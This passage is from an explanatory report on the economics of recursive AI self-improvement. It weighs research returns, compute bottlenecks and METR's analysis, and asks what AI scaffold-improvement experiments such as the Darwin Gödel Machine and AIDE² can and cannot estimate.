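Each doubling of S takes about 1.41 times as much effort as the last if r is 2, twice as much if r is 1, and four times as much if r is one half. If the number of human researchers stays constant, each doubling takes longer than the last whatever the value of r, which is the complexity brake. But if AI does the research and its labour grows in proportion to S, the workforce doubles each time S does. The next doubling then takes about 0.71 times as long with r at 2, the same time with r at 1, and twice as long with r at one half.

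Progress could therefore accelerate even if Allen and Greaves are right that each advance is harder than the last. Their conclusion requires r to be below 1, which the complexity of the brain does not establish. Naam's assumption that difficulty grows with the square of intelligence corresponds to an r of one half.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) extends the reasoning to a network of research fields. Progress in one field can make research in others more productive, and higher economic output can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns. A loop that looks weak within one field could therefore matter more if it also helped engineers design chips, as AlphaEvolve has.

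Computing power may be a separate constraint. If a laboratory can run only 100 large experiments a month, a hundred times as many AI researchers could choose those experiments more carefully but not run more of them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how easily research labour can replace computing power, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. The two appear to be substitutes in one version of their model and complements in the other, so the data do not settle the question.

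METR's note accompanies a 2026 paper by nine economists, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which divides the overall feedback into separate links. The most uncertain link is how much an increase in model capabilities speeds up progress in algorithms. METR lists several reasons an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and computing power, but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

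The scaffold loops can help estimate some of the quantities in such models, but not the most important ones.

| Quantity | Evidence from the scaffold loops |
|---|---|
| Cost of raising a frozen model's task score | About $530 to $730 per point for the Darwin Gödel Machine and its control on SWE-bench |
| Effect of a better scaffold on the ability to improve agents | Large when the original improver was poor (hyperagents); none detected when it was good (AIDE²) |
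| Effect of a better model on the ability to improve scaffolds | Direction only: GPT-4 often succeeded where GPT-3.5 usually failed |
| Effect of a better model on progress in training algorithms | No direct estimate |
| Return to software research, r | No estimate |
| How easily labour can replace computing power in AI research | No estimate |

The loops cannot be used to estimate METR's most uncertain link because they keep the model's capabilities fixed and mostly measure progress on benchmarks rather than in training new models. A benchmark percentage cannot stand in for S, since it has a ceiling and a ten-point gain does not correspond to any known improvement in training efficiency. AIDE² comes closest because its tasks include training small models, but its ignition test changed the scaffold and did not compare models of different ability.

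A more informative experiment would give models of increasing ability the same research budget, ask each to improve a training method, and measure how much computing power the new method saves. Varying the budget for proposing ideas separately from the budget for testing them would also show how far one can replace the other. Results from small training runs might not hold for the largest ones, so AI companies' own records would still be needed. In its note, METR asks the companies to publish more of them.
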